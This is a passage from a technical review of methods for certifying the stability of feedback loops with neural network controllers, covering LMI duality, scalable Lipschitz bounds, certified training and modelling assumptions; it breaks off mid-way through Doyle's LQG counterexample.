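A failed search can sometimes yield a proof of instability. Every semidefinite program has a dual, and when the original LMI has no solution, the dual conditions must have one. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a solution can prove instability for continuous-time loops of a stable linear system and ReLUs without biases. In these loops, doubling the starting state doubles the whole trajectory. Stability near the equilibrium is therefore equivalent to stability from every starting state, and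 one starting state that leads to instability is enough to disprove both.

Suppose the loop has a nonzero state x* from which it moves straight outwards or stays put. Its rate of change there is Ax* + Bw* = λx* for some λ ≥ 0, where w* is the vector of ReLU outputs at x*. If h is the vector that stacks x* and w*, then the matrix H = hhᵀ satisfies all the dual conditions, which are linear in H. The solver may return a matrix that doesn't have this form, but if its H has rank one, we can factor it as hhᵀ and recover x* from h. The run that starts at x* is e^{λt}x*, which never converges to zero.

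In one example with two states and five ReLUs, the solver returned a rank-one H with λ ≈ 0.104 and x* ≈ (−0.63, −0.78). A run from (1, 1) converges to zero, so a simulation started there would have suggested a stable loop. In another example, the original LMI proved stability, although the LMI with single-step Zames–Falb multipliers had no solution.

When H has a higher rank, the result is inconclusive, so Nishinaka and colleagues use a hierarchy of larger LMIs. The Nth has N blocks, which stand for h, λh, λ²h and so on, linked by extra equations. Each level excludes some false solutions that the level below allows. For a third loop, the first two levels were inconclusive, and the third level returned a rank-one matrix with λ ≈ 0.486, which proved instability. Nishinaka and colleagues have not proved that the hierarchy always reaches an answer, and they do not yet know what it means for stability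 when a higher level has no solution. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (2024) also applies duality to the LMIs with single-step Zames–Falb multipliers, because the failure of those LMIs does not by itself settle whether the loop is stable.

A rank-one solution always describes growth (or standing still) along a straight line. A loop that diverges in widening oscillations has no such line, so no level of the hierarchy can detect the divergence. In discrete time, lifting could turn some oscillations into rank-one solutions. For example, the four-step cycle at α ≈ 1.579 becomes a single fixed state in the lifted loop.

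## What happens to the certificates as networks grow?

The controllers for the pendulum and the car have 64 neurons each, and a solver finds a sector certificate for the car in about a second. With a few thousand neurons, the same kind of test takes many minutes and can exhaust a laptop's memory. To certify larger networks, researchers either break the computation into smaller pieces or keep less information about the network, which makes the proven bounds looser.

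### Where the size comes from

The sector test must hold for every combination of plant states and neuron outputs, so its matrix has one row for each state and each neuron, plus a few for modelling errors and disturbances. The matrix for the docking spacecraft has 522 rows: four for states, two for error signals, two for disturbances and 514 for neurons (counting the two in the network's output layer). Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of entries, and the computation needed to solve the test grows even faster. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) reports solving times for a closely related semidefinite program on networks with one hidden layer: 5 seconds with 500 neurons, 82 seconds with 1,500 and 735 seconds with 3,000. Doubling the network from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied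 the time by about nine.

Constraints that compare successive time steps take more computation because they also enlarge the Lyapunov matrix P. With sector constraints alone, P has one row for each of the car's four states and ten distinct entries. The off-by-one IQC needs a filter that stores one number per neuron from the previous step, so the 64 neurons add 64 filter states, and P grows to 68 rows and 2,346 distinct entries. If the constraint also uses the next time step, the filter must store a second number per neuron, and P reaches 132 rows and 8,778 distinct entries. Those entries would account for most of the unknowns in the slowest of Pauli and colleagues' car computations.

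### Replacing the network with its Lipschitz constant

The small-gain test takes much less computation because it uses only one number to describe the network, its Lipschitz constant L. The loop is stable if the product of L and the plant's gain is below one. The matrix in this test has rows for the plant's signals and the network's outputs but none for the hidden neurons, so its size does not depend on the network's depth.

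A stable plant with one neuron shows what the test loses. Take x⁺ = 0.5x + u with u = −0.8 tanh(x). The plant's gain from u to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the controller's Lipschitz constant is 0.8. The product is 1.6, so the small-gain test fails. The loop is nevertheless stable, and the sector test proves it with V = x² and w = tanh(x):

(0.5x − 0.8w)² − x² + 0.8w(x − w) = −0.75x² − 0.16w²

The small-gain test must fail here because it uses only the controller's Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the controller reacts but not in which direction. The controller u = +0.8 tanh(x) has the same constant, and it makes a small state grow by about 30 percent per step. The test can also never certify a network that stabilises an unstable plant, because such a plant has infinite gain.

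Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. An upper bound is enough for a valid proof, and the simplest one is the product of each layer's largest amplification. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this product rule and corrects some of the constants used in it. For example, the sigmoid activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, but some earlier work used 1. Over ten layers, that error makes the product about a million times larger.

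Even with correct constants for each layer, the product can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer of a ReLU network doubles one signal and halves another, and the second layer halves the first signal and doubles the second. Each layer amplifies by at most 2, so the product bound is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

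### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, avoids much of this loss. It applies the incremental gain test to the network alone, without a plant or a function V. If δ marks the difference between two runs, x is the network's input and y its output, LipSDP searches for weights λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest ρ such that, for all differences,

‖δy‖² − ρ‖δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ δwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≤ 0

The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. In the two-signal example, the weights 0.25 and 4 give ρ = 1, so the bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The left side becomes −(δx − 0.5δw)² for the first signal and −(δx − 2δw)² for the second.

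Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. The first has a weight for every neuron, as above. The second takes less computation and uses a single weight for each layer, but its best bound in the example is 2.125, because the two neurons need very different weights. The third, which takes the most computation, adds weights for pairs of neurons and turned out to be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample, a small network that approximates a cosine. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the pairwise version allows a bound arbitrarily close to zero.

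The error lies in an inequality that compares how much two neurons change between runs. Suppose one tanh neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from 2 to 3.2. The second neuron's input rises more, but its output rises by only 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the first, because tanh is nearly flat there. The inequality wrongly rules this case out. Comparing the values of two neurons within a single run is still valid, since both points lie on the same curve. Some pairwise constraints on differences are valid for ReLU, and the complete set of constraints from Vahedi Noori and colleagues includes them.

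Like the control test, LipSDP is hard to scale to large networks. To reach 500 layers of 100 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. The version with one weight per neuron took about 12 minutes. Splitting the network brings back some of the product bound's looseness, because multiplying the bounds ignores whether the directions one piece stretches are the ones the next piece stretches.

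### Smaller pieces without a looser bound

Each layer of a feedforward network exchanges signals only with the layers next to it, so most of the LipSDP matrix is zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use this pattern to replace the large matrix condition with many small ones. They rely on a theorem about sparse matrices, which implies that the large matrix has no positive eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that also have none, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. With 50 neurons per layer, each small matrix has about 100 rows. The bound is identical to LipSDP's, and on random networks of up to 50 layers the computation was much faster, especially beyond 20 layers. Xue and colleagues had also hoped to tighten the bound with pairwise weights, but in a later footnote they acknowledge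 the counterexample and withdraw those versions as certificates.

Chordal decomposition loses no accuracy, but the solver must handle all the pieces together, so memory use grows with depth. In a control loop, the plant feeds the network's output back to its input. This turns the chain of layers into a ring, which breaks the pattern that the decomposition requires. One way to restore the pattern is to include the plant's signals in every piece.

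### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. Write Λᵢ for the diagonal matrix of layer i's neuron weights and Wᵢ for its weight matrix, and start with M₀ = I. For activation slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP's condition is equivalent to requiring that each of the matrices

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

be positive definite, together with one condition on the output layer. Each Mᵢ is only as large as its layer and carries forward everything the later layers need to know about the earlier ones.

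This loses nothing for given weights, but choosing the weights one layer at a time does. ECLipsE picks Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer, and never revises the choice, even if it works badly for a later layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, ignores even the next layer. It uses the same weight for every neuron in a layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no solver.

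For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP and by 2 for the other two. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP with a weight per neuron exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers, while ECLipsE still finished at 100 layers and gave bounds very close to LipSDP's wherever both finished. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000.

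For the two-signal network, the methods give these bounds:

| Method | Bound (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' amplifications | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.87 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 2.125 |
| ECLipsE | 1 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 1 |

Syed and Hu (2025) show in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that a formula can also give each neuron its own weight. One of their formulas, ECLipsE-GC, divides a constant by the sum of the absolute entries in the neuron's row of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. It gives a bound of exactly 1 in the example, but did less well on larger networks. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. On a three-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits, its bound was worse than ECLipsE-Fast's (20.58 against 19.66). Since every formula gives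 a valid upper bound, Syed and Hu recommend computing them all and keeping the smallest.

All these bounds hold for every possible input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead limits the input to a ball, which allows a tighter slope range for each neuron, much as local sectors do. The bound approaches the exact local value as the ball shrinks, and the computation still grows only linearly with depth. Using such a bound in a control loop would also require a proof that the state stays in the ball.

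### Keeping the direction of the feedback

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, published in September 2026, Wang, Seiler, Dullerud and Hu describe the whole network by one quadratic inequality that is richer than a Lipschitz bound. Let ξ collect the signals that reach the network from the rest of the loop (the plant and filter states, the modelling error and the disturbance), and let w be the network's output. The inequality is

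δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw ≤ 0

where the solver can choose the matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One LMI proves that the network satisfies this inequality. A second LMI, which contains no hidden neurons, proves that the loop has the stated gain with any component that satisfies it. The small-gain test is the special case in which Y₁ is −I, Y₂ is I/L² and Y₃ is zero.

The product of input and output in the middle term is what preserves the direction of the feedback. For the controller w = −0.8 tanh(x), a valid choice is δw(δw + 0.8δx) ≤ 0, which says that the output moves against the input by at most 0.8 times as much. With the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where the small-gain test failed, this single inequality is enough:

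(0.5δx + δw)² − δx² − 1.25δw(δw + 0.8δx) = −0.75δx² − 0.25δw²

The subtracted term is never positive, so the distance between two runs must shrink.

Splitting the full test into two LMIs does not make it more conservative, but the LMI for the network still has a row for every neuron. To shrink it, the method runs a fast Lipschitz routine such as ECLipsE on all layers except the last and keeps the neuron weights that the routine finds. It then eliminates those layers one at a time, as ECLipsE does. The size of the remaining LMIs depends only on the dimensions of the plant's signals and the widths of the last two layers. For a plant with one state and a network with 50 neurons per layer, the larger LMI has 104 rows at any depth. The full test would need 3,004 rows for 60 layers and 250,004 rows for 5,000 layers.

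The drawback is that the Lipschitz routine chooses the early layers' weights without regard to the plant. The method partly compensates by alternating between two steps. It holds Y₁ fixed while it optimises P, Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's weights, then holds the network's part fixed and improves Y₁. In the next round, the Lipschitz routine uses the new Y₁ to determine which input directions matter most. If the program finds no certificate within a set number of rounds (ten in the experiments), it reports "unknown", though the full test might still succeed.

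### From 20 layers to 5,000

The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and used 50 neurons per layer. The first plant has one state,

x⁺ = −0.5x + (sum of the network's 50 outputs) + 0.5q + 0.4d

where q comes from a modelling error and d is a disturbance. The second has five states. The table gives the lowest incremental gain that each approach could certify, using whichever Lipschitz routine worked best.

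| Layers | Plant 1: full test | New method | Small gain | Plant 2: full test | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 80 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 | out of memory | 7.73 | 9.35 |
| 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

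A chordal version of the full test gave the same bounds and ran out of memory at the same depth. At 60 layers, the new method's bounds are within 1 percent of the full test's, while the small-gain bounds are 11 and 20 percent higher. Beyond that depth the full test gives no result to compare with, so we cannot tell how much of the 6.92 at 5,000 layers is slack.

The Lipschitz routine matters at least as much as the control test. For the 100-layer network with the first plant, the new method's bound ranged from 6.49 to 10.32 depending on the routine, so small gain with the best routine (7.35) beat the new method with the worst. Up to 100 layers, the best routine was EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and solves it by gradient steps to save memory. Its results seem to depend heavily on the network or the settings. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on moderately sized networks,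 they got bounds 10 to 100 times the simple product bound. At 5,000 layers, EP-LipSDP ran out of memory and ECLipsE needed more than an hour, so the last row uses formulas like those of Syed and Hu.

In the docking case, the full test fits in memory and gives a bound of 1.15. The new method gives 1.23, which is 7 percent higher than the full test's bound, and small gain gives 1.79, which is 56 percent higher. The new method's larger LMI has 266 rows, about half the full test's 522, because the network is wide rather than deep. For most controllers of this size, the full test is still the better choice.

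Both synthetic plants are stable without control. The first has a gain of about 1.43 with the network and the modelling error removed, so a bound of 6.41 limits how much they can increase the gain but does not show that the network improves anything. In the docking case, the linear controller already stabilises the spacecraft without the network's correction. The theory requires the system to be stable without the network, as does every test based on the global sector [0, 1], so the pendulum's controller would fail these tests at any size.

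The reported running times also cover only the final successful check, although the new method has to check candidate gains one at a time. Finding a gain to within 0.01 in a range of width 10 takes about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range, and hundreds by lowering the candidate in steps of 0.01. In the timing comparison, which used narrower networks with 20 neurons per layer and at most 120 layers, the new method took about as long as small gain.

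Finally, the method assumes that each activation function acts on one neuron at a time and that its slope stays between 0 and 1. ReLU and tanh satisfy these assumptions, but transformer attention layers do not. Luo and colleagues review separate Lipschitz bounds for those layers.

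## Can a controller be trained so that its certificate holds?

Every test so far treats the network's weights as fixed. If a test fails, an engineer would like to change the weights until it passes, preferably without losing much reward. This is harder than checking a finished network.

### Why the joint search is not convex

The stability condition is an LMI only when the controller's weights are fixed. If the weights are also unknown, the condition contains products of the weights with entries of P and, in the neurons' terms, with the multipliers λᵢ.

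The set of stabilising controllers can be non-convex, so a straight line between two of them can pass through unstable ones. For example, consider a plant with two states and two inputs, where each input sets the next value of one state, so x₁⁺ = u₁ and x₂⁺ = u₂. The controller u = (3x₂, 0) brings both states to zero in two steps, and so does u = (0, 3x₁). Their average, u = (1.5x₂, 1.5x₁), makes the state grow by half at every step.

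For linear controllers u = Kx, a change of variables removes the difficulty. The stability condition is an LMI in the new unknowns Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, and K = YQ⁻¹ recovers the controller. In the example, V = 0.1x₁² + x₂² certifies one controller and V = x₁² + 0.1x₂² certifies the other. Averaging their Q and Y matrices gives roughly u = (0.27x₂, 0.27x₁), which is stable.

The design problem also stays convex if the network is part of the plant model and its weights are fixed. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (Shah and Cortés, 2025) uses LMIs to compute a controller for such plants. It treats the network's nonlinearities as uncertainties, which keeps the problem convex but makes the design conservative. Shah and Cortés also warn that adding stability constraints to reinforcement learning can slow training and restrict what the network can express.

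### Projecting onto the certified controllers

Junnarkar and colleagues trained controllers to keep a required disk margin (tolerance of combined gain and phase errors). Their controller has a small internal state as well as neurons. A substitution like the one above makes their matrix condition convex in the controller, the Lyapunov matrix and the neurons' multipliers together. Only the multiplier for the plant's uncertainty has to stay fixed. Each round of training has these steps:

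1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward, ignoring the margin.
2. A semidefinite program tries to certify the new weights as they stand. If it succeeds, training continues from them.
3. If it fails, the program translates the weights into the new variables and finds the nearest point that satisfies the matrix condition. This supplies a new Lyapunov matrix and new multipliers for the neurons.
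4. With those held fixed, a last projection finds the certified weights closest to the ones that training proposed.

The last step is necessary because translating back from the new variables gives some certified controller, but not necessarily the closest one.

The test system is a cart carrying a flexible rod, with a force of up to 20 newtons on the cart. The reward is higher for smaller states and forces, and a run of two seconds can earn at most 4,000. The required margin covers gain changes of about 3 decibels or phase changes of 20 degrees. Two unconstrained networks earned about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller trained by the same method to the same margin about 1,500. Requiring the certificate therefore lowered the network's reward by about a quarter, but the certified network still earned about 50% more than the certified linear controller. The rewards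 are averages over three runs, and the certified network was trained at half the learning rate of the others to keep training steady.

The certificate uses the global sector [0, 1] for tanh, so the linear part of the controller has to stabilise the cart on its own. The neurons can then improve the reward, within limits.

The certificate also applies to a simpler system than the one simulated. Junnarkar and colleagues trained on the flexible rod but computed the margin for a rigid one, to show that a simple model can be used for design. With the published masses, a rapidly alternating force moves the flexible rod's tip in the opposite direction from the rigid model, with about an eighth of the amplitude. The margin covers only gain factors between 0.70 and 1.43, so it does not include this difference. The control loop with the flexible rod performed well in simulation, but this certificate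 does not prove it stable.

### Training first and certifying afterwards

Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave the certificate out of training. Their networks may contain loops among the hidden units, so training has to ensure that the hidden equation has exactly one solution. For example, a single ReLU unit with η = max(0, 2η + y) has two solutions when y = −1 (η = 0 and η = 1) and none when y = 1. To prevent this, the training program projects the hidden weight matrix after every update so that the absolute values in each row add up to less than one.

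Training can also minimise a simulated cost and leave the certificate until afterwards. Once the weights are frozen, a solver looks for P and the multipliers. If it finds them, the engineer accepts the controller. If not, training resumes with a penalty proportional to the largest positive eigenvalue of the test matrix, or starts again with a different architecture or from a linear controller that already has a certificate. The guarantee does not depend on how training went, because the final test uses only the finished weights. The process may never produce a controller that passes, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui call it a heuristic.

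The paper also doesn't show the whole procedure at work. Its certified example, the two-unit controller whose cost bound was 21 percent too high, has weights that were chosen without training. That controller avoids the usual problem with unstable plants by using a leaky ReLU whose slope never falls below 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the paper how often trained networks pass, or how much performance they lose in order to pass.

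A variant certifies how closely a network imitates a controller that is already known to be safe. In model predictive control, a computer solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future at every time step and applies the solution's first command. This can be too slow for fast machines. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a predictive controller designed to tolerate errors in its own commands up to a fixed size. If the trained network's commands differ from the predictive controller's by no more than that amount along the closed-loop path, the controller's stability and constraint guarantees also hold for the network. With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

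### Controllers that are stable for every weight setting

A third approach chooses an architecture that keeps the loop stable throughout training. The simplest case is the system q⁺ = aq, which is stable when |a| < 1. If a = tanh(θ), every real θ gives a stable system, so gradient descent on θ needs no constraint. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) applies the same idea to a recurrent neural network. A formula turns unconstrained parameters into weights that make the network contracting, meaning that any two runs with the same input converge exponentially to each other.

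A stable network can still destabilise a plant when the two form a loop. The Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by giving the network only the error in a model's prediction of the next measurement. The network adds its output to the command of a base controller, which must already stabilise the plant.

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d with the base controller u = −0.8x. If the model is exact, the prediction error at each step is just the previous disturbance d, whatever the controller did. Adding q times this error to the command gives

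x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + d(k) + q d(k−1)

which is stable for every q. Adding q times the state itself, as in the common "residual" design, gives a growth factor of 0.4 + q, which is stable only for q between −1.4 and 0.6.

The freedom shrinks if the model is wrong. Suppose the true factor is 1.3 and the model assumes 1.2. The prediction error then contains 0.1x(k−1), which depends on the controller, and the loop is stable only for q between −10 and 5. The network therefore also needs a limit on its gain when the model is imperfect.

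*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined this design with RENs. It proved that, if the model is exact, the design produces all and only the contracting closed loops with a finite incremental gain, both for linear plants and for nonlinear plants whose full state is measured. In these cases, the restriction to stable controllers excludes nothing useful. For nonlinear plants with partial measurements, the closed loop may not contract. In the paper's counterexample, a one-state plant with an absolute value in it, two runs under the same constant disturbance settle into different motions. The distance between such runs still stays bounded, with a bound that grows with the disturbance.

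They tested the controllers on three problems:

- **A reward that ignores stability.** The cost in a three-state problem was lowest for zero control, which leaves the plant unstable. The trained controller reduced its effort and stayed stable.
- **Short training runs.** On a two-state linear problem whose optimal controller is close to instability, the Youla design came near the optimal cost. Residual networks did not, and some that looked stable over the 100-second training runs became unstable in longer tests.
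- **An uncertain plant.** On a linearised cart and pole with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, the Youla design with a gain limit was stable over the whole range. Its cost was close to that of the best fixed linear controller designed with the mass known. A residual network with long short-term memory units performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles.

In these tests the guarantee reduced reward only slightly and made training smoother. A residual network with a small enough gain to guarantee stability did far worse, so the choice of input matters as much as the constraint. Barbara and colleagues say the main drawback is the need for a good observer, and implicitly a good model. Large RENs can also be slow, because they solve an equation at every step.

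*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) adds the output of a REN to a quadrotor's standard position controller. It compares this combination with the same controller without the network and with nonlinear model predictive control. The first two rows of the table give averages over 30 simulated flights, excluding crashes, with the crash rate in brackets. The last row is for a loop that needs more thrust than the motors can produce.

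| Test | Standard controller | Predictive control | With REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 30% heavier than modelled | 0.89 m (7%) | 0.78 m (10%) | 0.62 m (0%) |
| Sideways push of 15 newtons | 0.65 m (7%) | 0.71 m (27%) | 0.34 m (3%) |
| Vertical loop beyond the motors' limits | 5.47 m | 1.06 m | 1.19 m |

The network computed each command in 0.58 milliseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for predictive control. It also had the lowest tracking error on a real drone in strong wind. The single crash under the 15-newton push shows that the paper's "universal stability guarantees" have conditions. The proof assumes an exact model and a base controller that makes the loop contracting. If the model has errors, the REN's gain must be limited. The heavier drone flew well in its test, but that test therefore falls outside the basic proof.

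Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, proves a similar but simpler result for continuous-time plants with a measured state and an input that enters linearly. A controller makes an equilibrium locally exponentially stable if and only if it can be written as a linear feedback that stabilises the linearised plant, plus the output of a dynamical system that is itself locally exponentially stable. An engineer can train the added system freely as long as it keeps that property, but the guarantee is local and the result does not give the size of the region of attraction.

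### Training against counterexamples

The methods above either describe neurons by quadratic constraints or rely on a base controller. In April 2026, Junnarkar and colleagues published a method that trains the controller and V together and then checks the inequalities on the actual functions. It uses α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program that splits a box of inputs into smaller boxes until its bounds are tight enough.

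The one-neuron loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) shows how this works. One way to prove that x shrinks for every starting value from 1 to 2 is to bound the two terms separately. Over the whole range, this bounds the next state by 2.4 − 0.61 = 1.79, which doesn't prove that x shrinks, because x might start at 1. Splitting the range into halves also fails, but splitting it into quarters works. The bounds on the next state are then 0.89, 1.12, 1.38 and 1.65, each below the smallest x in its quarter (1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75). α,β-CROWN splits in the same way but uses tighter bounds.

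An LMI method supplies the initial controller and a quadratic V. A second network computes a factor that multiplies V and can change the shape of its level sets but never make it negative. In each round, the program samples random states and disturbances, and searches for counterexamples by following the gradient towards points where the inequalities fail. The loss penalises every violation found and includes a term that rewards a larger certified region. The search region expands when several rounds pass without a violation. After training, the controller and V are fixed, and α,β-CROWN finds the largest level set of V it can verify.

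The test system is a pendulum like the one in the first section, and its controller has two internal states and eight ReLU units. One experiment requires a gain of at most 100 from torque disturbances to the state. The other requires stability when the delivered torque may differ from the command by up to 25 percent. The table shows the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and the total computing time.

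| Method | Gain bound: area | Time | Uncertain torque: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI test of the initial controller | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Same controller, trained V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Trained controller and V | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final area in the first experiment is 78 times the area from the LMI test, but changing the test accounts for a factor of 51 and training for only about 1.5. The LMI test might also have done better if it could have changed the initial V as well as the multipliers and the level. For the trained V, the counterexample search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, so α,β-CROWN missed at most about 5 percent of the area.

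The experiments maximise area and do not measure a reward, so they don't show how much performance is lost by requiring the certificate. A gain bound of 100 is also a weak guarantee. The measurable drawback is computing time, which is hundreds or thousands of times longer than for the LMI on a system with only four states. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

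Two details limit the guarantee. The areas depend on the assumption that the controller's internal state starts at a suitable value for each starting position of the pendulum. Both sides of the inequality are zero at the equilibrium, so the check leaves out a small region around it, where the proof needs a separate argument.

### When a network provably beats linear control

Requiring a certificate reduces performance, but a certified network can still do better than a certified linear controller. In the example from the performance section, the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1, Calafiore and El Ghaoui's clipped ReLU network has a lower expected sum of x² than any linear controller that respects the limit without clipping. The difference comes from the first move, averaged over starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1.

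A linear controller with any finite amount of memory has no stored history at the start, so its first command has the form κx₀ + c, where κ and c are constants. This command respects the limit for every starting state only if |κ| + |c| is at most 1. Under that constraint, the expected value of x₁², which is (1.5 + κ)²/3 + c², is smallest at κ = −1 and c = 0, where it equals 1/12. Memory at later steps cannot offset this term, because every later term is at least zero.

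The network, with its gain of −1.5 near zero, drives the state to zero in one step from any start within 2/3 of zero and in two steps from any other start, and its expected x₁² is 1/36. Without discounting, its total cost is 0.361, compared with at least 0.417 for every admissible linear controller with memory and 0.444 for the best one without memory. The network's cost is still lower when control effort is penalized, as long as the weight on u² is below 8/41, or about 0.195. Above that weight, the proven bounds don't establish whether the network or a linear controller has the lower cost.

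On a two-state unstable plant with the same kind of limit, a clipped linear controller had an average cost of about 1.36 over 200,000 random starts. The best unclipped linear gain that Calafiore and El Ghaoui found had a cost of 3.35. This comparison is numerical, since the first cost is a sample average and the second comes from a grid search.

No such theorem can hold against all nonlinear controllers, because the networks are among them. For the one-state plant, however, the limit on u means that no controller can bring |x₁| below max(1.5|x₀| − 1, 0). The clipped controller achieves this bound from every start and then brings the state to zero, so it is optimal among all controllers.

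## What must be true of the plant for a certificate to hold?

A certificate's proof applies to a machine only if the machine satisfies the proof's assumptions. Anyone can check the certificate's matrices, but an engineer has to establish that the assumptions hold, by measurement or by design.

### Where each assumption enters the proof

The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time fails in the one-neuron loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x), which has a certificate for |x| ≤ 3.32. The second row uses the version of the certificate that allows for actuator errors of up to 10 percent.

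| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the next state | To compute V(x⁺) − V(x) | If the growth factor is 1.3, starts beyond 2.64 diverge |
| Δ contains the real modelling error | To add terms for Δ whose total is never negative | If the actuator delivers 70% of each command, starts beyond 2.78 diverge |
| The equilibrium is known | To measure V and the sectors from it | If the sensor reads 0.3 too high, the loop settles at −0.40 |
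| The network gets the right measurements on time | To write each neuron's input in terms of the current state | If measurements arrive two steps late, small oscillations grow by about 10% per step |
| The loop is well posed | To follow a single trajectory from step to step | If the sensor reads x − 3u, the commands 0, 0.79 and −0.79 are all consistent with x = 0 |
| The run starts inside E | To begin the step-by-step argument | A start at 4.1 diverges even if the model is exact |

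In the first row, a run that starts at x = 3 moves to 1.3 × 3 − 0.8 tanh(3) ≈ 3.10, then to 3.24 and 3.41, and keeps growing. The certificate is still mathematically correct. Its test matrix has eigenvalues of about −0.03 and −0.97, but the matrix describes a plant with a growth factor of 1.2, and this plant's growth factor is 1.3.

The amount of model error a certificate can tolerate depends on the size of the certified region. At |x| = 3.32 the lower slope of the sector is 0.30, so V still decreases for any growth factor up to about 1.24, only 3 percent above the model's value. On the smaller interval |x| ≤ 2, the same controller tolerates factors up to 1.38. Solvers usually maximize the certified region, which in this example reduces the tolerance for errors not included in Δ.

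Some model errors come from the modeller's own approximations. The pendulum equations in the first section use a simple step-by-step approximation of the motion. Solving the linearised equations exactly over 0.02 seconds, with the torque held constant, gives

ω(k+1) = 0.345 θ(k) + 0.769 ω(k) + 0.469 u(k)

instead of coefficients of 0.392, 0.733 and 0.533 (the equation for θ also changes slightly). The approximation therefore overstates the effect of the torque by about 14 percent. The certificate worked out by hand in that section survives the correction, because one step now changes V by about −1.67θ² + 0.24θω − 0.34ω², which is still negative away from the equilibrium. That could not be known without repeating the calculation.

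Training choices can ensure that some of the assumptions hold. Yin and colleagues trained the pendulum's network without biases, which guarantees that the upright position with zero torque is an equilibrium. Other assumptions depend on the hardware. An accelerometer that responds to the motor within the same time step can create the circular equation in the fifth row, where the command depends on a measurement that depends on the command.

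*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, recommends stating the domain, assumptions and type of convergence with every stability claim. It calls claims of unconditional stability for neural controllers too broad. It also distinguishes stability from safety, since an asymptotically stable robot may pass through an obstacle on the way to its goal.

### Doyle's optimal controllers without margins

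Control engineers had an early warning about proofs that rely on an exact model. In the 1960s and 1970s, they learned to compute a controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear plant with random disturbances and noisy measurements. This linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements, with a feedback law that acts on the estimate. When the controller can measure the whole state, it needs no filter, and the optimal feedback law always tolerates phase errors of up to 60 degrees and has a gain margin of at least 6 decibels. Many engineers hoped for a similar guarantee with the filter included.

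Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a counterexample and an abstract of three words: "There are none." The plant has two states and one measurement:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

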